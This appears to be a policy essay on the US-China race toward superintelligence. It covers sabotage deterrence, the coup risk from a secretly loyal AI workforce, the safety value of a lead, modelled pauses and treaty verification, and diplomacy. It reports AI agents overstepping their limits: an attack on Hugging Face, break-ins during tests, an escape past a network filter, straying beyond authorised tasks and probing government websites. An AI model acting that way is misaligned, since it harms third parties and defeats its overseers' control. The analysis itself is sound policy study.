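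Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the standoff could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. This risk counts against better security, because measures that keep spies away from a model's weights also tend to keep saboteurs out. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and recommend security that can stop terrorists but not a superpower. Anyone who wants the United States to keep a long lead would have to reject that advice.

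Finally, sabotage may not work for long. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a project at all. They also expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave no small set of data centres to attack. MAIM plausibly describes what a frightened government might do, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent conflict.

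### The danger of winning

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could destroy American democracy even if nobody attacks and the leader keeps control of its AI. The company, project director or security officials in charge of the AI would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. An AI workforce might not refuse, and according to research that Fearon cites, it could be secretly loyal to one person. Katzke and Futerman think such an AI would need constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, but a secret race allows little of the time and public debate needed to work these out.

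Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply briefly that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home, though they don't include this among their three risks.

This danger is greatest if the government merges the leading developers into one project. Several American companies now keep overtaking one another, which makes it harder for any of them to dominate the rest. A merged project would end that protection and would also be the kind most likely to alarm Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues add that satellites could easily spot it and that many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese citizens.

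Supporters of a race can reply that a Chinese monopoly would carry the same dangers, with fewer checks on the people in charge. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy. This is a reason to prevent a Chinese monopoly, but an agreement that stopped both countries might prevent one as effectively as an American victory.

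Katzke and Futerman use invented scores to show when an agreement to hold back makes sense. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The lone racer scores only 2 because it still risks war, loss of control and dictatorship. If q is the chance that the other country holds back, the expected score is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing. With these scores, holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, or about 11%, so even weak verification would be enough.

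That result depends heavily on the scores. If letting a rival win alone were much worse than a race and scored −10 instead of 0, each country would need to be at least 58% sure that the other was holding back before holding back itself. If winning alone were worth more than 10, racing would always be better, however much the countries trusted each other. Fear of a Chinese monopoly is therefore a reason to demand better verification, but it doesn't make an agreement pointless.

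The fear that a rival will build superintelligence is also a reason not to stop alone. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it.

### When a lead becomes provocative

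How much a lead provokes a rival depends more on what the leader could do to that rival than on the lead's size in months. Nothing public suggests that the current American lead of six or seven months threatens China's nuclear weapons. A lead also becomes more dangerous when the follower loses hope of catching up, because it no longer has the option of racing instead of attacking. Chinese developers are close enough to keep trying. A lead of several years might seem more threatening to Beijing even if it seemed safer to Washington.

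When AI progress is fast, a short lead can alarm a rival as much as a long one, because each month of lead means a larger gap in ability. The rival also has less time to protect its weapons or negotiate, so it may feel that it has to act immediately or lose the chance.

It is less clear whether a rival should be able to see the lead. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither country knows what the other has, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage replies that speed itself leads developers to cut corners. Transparency would also reassure Beijing if it showed that American models can't find submarines, but alarm it if it showed that they can. Secrecy is still risky, because a country that can't measure its rival's AI may overestimate it, or may wrongly expect to win a war. Inspectors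 would therefore need to examine what the models can do.

The leader's statements matter because the follower has to guess how it would use its advantage. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and the Trump administration talks of "global AI dominance". Chinese officials could reasonably take both statements as warnings. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage. This would be very hard if rivals were confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and wanted to use it against them. It is more realistic that they would be unsure, in which case reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. In the numerical example, lowering the follower's estimate of the chance that the leader would abuse its advantage from 80% to 60% would make racing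 more attractive than attacking. A speech alone is unlikely to achieve that, because a leader that planned to dominate its rival would make the same speech. Inspections and limits on military use would be more convincing, especially if the United States accepted them while China could still respond to a breach.

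## What a lead can buy for safety

A lead gives the leader time to make its models safer, though it can also alarm a rival. If American developers are seven months ahead when AI becomes dangerous, they can stop for a few months, test their models, fix what they find and still be first. A two-week lead would force them to choose between testing and staying first. This is the best safety argument for staying ahead, and some people who want developers to slow down accept it.

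### The case for spending a lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known early version of the argument that a lead can improve safety. He expected AI to take over AI research and make years of progress in months, and thought this would be the worst possible time for a close race. He argued that the United States could spend part of a two-year lead on alignment, but would have no margin for safety if its lead were only two months. He also expected a clear lead to help in negotiations, because China would accept limits in return for a share of the benefits once it saw that it would lose.

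Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want a longer lead, both to allow more time for managing risks and to strengthen America's negotiating position. But they aren't sure that a slowdown would do more good than harm. If one became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automated research and push companies that crossed them to move resources into making further automation safer.

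Dario Amodei argued for protecting the lead well before he argued for using it to slow down. In early 2025 he wrote, as quoted by ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains why he now wants both. He thinks the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of that time, but can learn a great deal from today's. He believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, testing, more careful operations and research into what happens inside the models.

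Amodei wants each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Amodei also wants developers in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on their pace, with governments' help where the law makes that difficult, though he doesn't want developers to stop training. Finally, he wants democracies to seek an agreement with China.

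Delaying American AI capabilities by a year would use up most of the present lead. Suppose American developers did this by working at half speed for two years. In Gan's model with constant speeds, a lead of 7 points would shrink to just under 3 points if diffusion supplies 80% of Chinese progress. If diffusion supplies half, the lead would shrink to just under 1 point, which Epoch AI would count as a tie. A two-year delay would therefore require a longer lead or China's cooperation.

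ChinaTalk is more optimistic, and expects limits on American developers' compute or methods to shorten the lead but not eliminate it. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so halving their compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk also considers longer delays before release, which would probably preserve the true lead but wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

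### What Amodei says about China

Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", because he thinks democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as their lead allows. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his main requests as keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on smuggling and stopping unauthorised distillation.

He thinks a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could use AI-powered weapons such as drones to dominate democracies militarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful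 AI first.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger without showing how a better model would lead to military domination. Like Fearon, he notes that someone still has to build the weapons. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. That criticism is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese developers might lose control of AI and describes military domination as the danger if they don't.

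Amodei's claim that American companies are carefully preventing alignment risks is harder to defend. In his own September essay, he cites the attack on Hugging Face and says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese developers may well be less careful, but these incidents make it risky to assume that an American lead is safe.

### Weeks of pause and months of lead

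Developers did stop some of their work in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and press reports describe these cases:

| Company | What it stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its newest models for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack | Until 28 August |
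| Anthropic | External hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Its models' break-ins at three organisations during tests | Several weeks, according to a post of 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent's escape past a network filter during training on 20 September | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model strayed beyond its authorised tasks | No new date given when it shelved the release |

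The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to a different cause, its agents' probing of US government websites during the summer.

Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work for two weeks, it would have used up only about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead over China. The actual pause used up less, because OpenAI continued its other work and other American developers kept working. A company that pauses alone mainly risks falling behind its American rivals.

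The pauses show that companies will accept weeks of delay after their own systems misbehave, but not that any will accept months of delay before a serious accident has happened, which the argument for a lead requires. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. That is the company's own account, and since February its policy has made a pause conditional on a significant lead over competitors.

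### The lead as an argument against braking

Some technology executives have used the race with China to argue for fewer safety rules. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an essay opposing safety regulation, Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI.

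Officials use the lead in the same way. Sacks's claim that every month counts implies that the United States has none to spare. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call on the grounds that the United States was ahead and must not lose its advantage. On this reasoning, the United States should not give up any of its lead, whether that lead is small or large.

Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse for not regulating the pace of AI. Supporters of a longer lead could respond by saying in advance how much of it they would give up by slowing down, and what evidence would make them do so. Many of the Chinese strengths people cite have little to do with how far the United States could slow down. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

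How much of its lead the US would lose by slowing down also depends on what a rule requires. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years, and argues that safety regulation would reduce that lead too little to decide the race. This is a good answer to people who oppose testing requirements because of China, but it doesn't cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

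### Stopping alone

Gan has calculated how restraint might change the chance of catastrophe, using a full version of the model described earlier that includes danger and safety research as well as how fast the follower catches up. In this version, using a capable AI model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both risks. A year of it at the normal level cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. A developer that stops improving its AI models can put more compute into safety research.

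The starting point is a judgment by the AI Futures Project that the leader has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if it goes at full speed from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan adds a racing follower and begins each pause at the start of that period:

| What the countries do | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
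| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

In this model, the leader can stop alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and stopping for that long removes most of the risk. If the follower stops too, the risk falls by only another two points. An agreement is valuable mainly because it lets both countries stop for longer than a year.

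All five figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI, for example by using its own AI to intervene against the other's. This is close to assuming that the first country gains the decisive advantage that might provoke an attack. If each country's AI instead remains dangerous until that country finishes, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe rather than 7%. The risk is higher because the follower still goes through the dangerous period, and Gan assumes it learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

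In the model, some domestic rules increase the risk of catastrophe. One rule makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. Without a follower, this rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but with a follower racing, it raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. Another rule, which requires researchers to use older AI models for their work, raises the global chance to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late, when AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two countries have very dangerous AI instead of one.

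This result counts against saving the whole lead for the most dangerous stage. Gan finds that restraint throughout works better. If the leader always puts 5% of its compute into improving its models and 25% into safety, the global risk is 41%. If it puts only the normal 5% into safety, even the best constant share for improving its models leaves a risk of 57%, so the extra safety work matters as much as the slower pace.

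### Why an agreement has a clock

A joint pause freezes both countries' models and the gap between them, but the countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly broke the agreement after two years would have 16 times its starting compute, enough for about four times the research capacity. It would reach the leader's frozen level in 5.74 months instead of 12, so the leader would have less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

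Inspectors therefore have to look harder as the pause goes on. Gan's example gives each country 2.5 points if both keep the agreement and 1 point if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts and the cheat gets only the 1 point for racing. With a chance q of getting caught, cheating is worth

q + 3.2(1 − q)

This equals 2.5 when q is about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating without catching most of it. If they find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence then requires

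m ≥ 0.383/w

Monitoring costs each country 27m points, and the agreement is worth 1.5 points more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
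|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, which is worth 1 point, than pay for the inspections. A government might also want more than a 32% chance of detecting cheating, but raising that chance to 90% would take six times as much monitoring from the first day, which neither country would pay for.

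Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the results don't forecast how long a treaty would last. The treaty's end date changes a great deal with the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the end date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower makes a binding promise to do as much safety research as the leader, the end date moves to month 25.5.

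The assumed pace of Chinese research matters just as much. Gan's baseline puts Chinese developers' own research at 13% of the American pace, but the compute comparison in the worked model suggested roughly 30% to 45%. The agreement lasts eight months if the figure is 27%, and only two and a half months if it is 42%.

The game also uses milder risks than the rest of Gan's model. If an unrestrained race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so threatening to restart it wouldn't deter the rival. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

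A more robust conclusion is that as chips accumulate, a pause leaves less time to respond to cheating. But this matters only if temporarily overtaking the leader has some value. In Gan's baseline, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind but still finish first.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer agreement in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its chips, inspectors count them and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Developers also have to make their research public, which lets other countries catch up under inspection. The AI Futures Project expects that without the agreement, superintelligence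 would arrive in 2030.

Plan A thus gives up much of the lead on purpose, which should make the deal easier for China to accept. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing won't agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. But equality also shortens the time Gan expects an agreement to last, because a country that cheats moves ahead at once. In Gan's example, an agreement between equals lasts 12.4 months if a 12-month lead is enough to be decisive, and can't start if six months is enough. Plan A's pause lasts five years. It comes at a later stage than Gan's and relies on much tighter control of chips, so Gan's numbers don't apply directly, but Plan A would still need much cheaper or better inspections than those in the example.

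One critic who replied to the announcement thinks inspectors would be wrong to focus on data centres. If researchers can publish freely, someone may find a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware elsewhere. The critic would restrict the publication of research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the developers' safety claims. Another commenter asked how a deal could survive once both governments secretly shared such a method, since each could run it without the other knowing.

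Other commenters would limit the supply of chips instead of trying to slow algorithmic progress. One thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The timescale is a guess, but the proposal addresses the cause of Gan's clock. If neither country installed more chips, a secret programme that began late in the pause would have no more compute than one that began on the first day.

### Talks with Beijing

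The United States and China are still far from an agreement of this kind. They held a first dialogue on AI in 2024. After Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the reporting channel but still listed coordination with China as something for Washington to pursue. Such a channel could help the two countries deal with an escaped AI system, but it doesn't limit the AI systems either country trains.

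American strength may not be enough to get such limits. Salib thinks Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. But Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths, and that America's AI boom depends on many data centre components from China. Export controls on chips may therefore give the United States less bargaining power than its lead in models suggests.

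The language of the American debate may also make talks harder. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and suggests talking about what both countries stand to lose. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei does want to hold China back, so softer language alone won't resolve the dispute. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates, so Beijing would need to know which controls Washington would lift if China accepted inspections.
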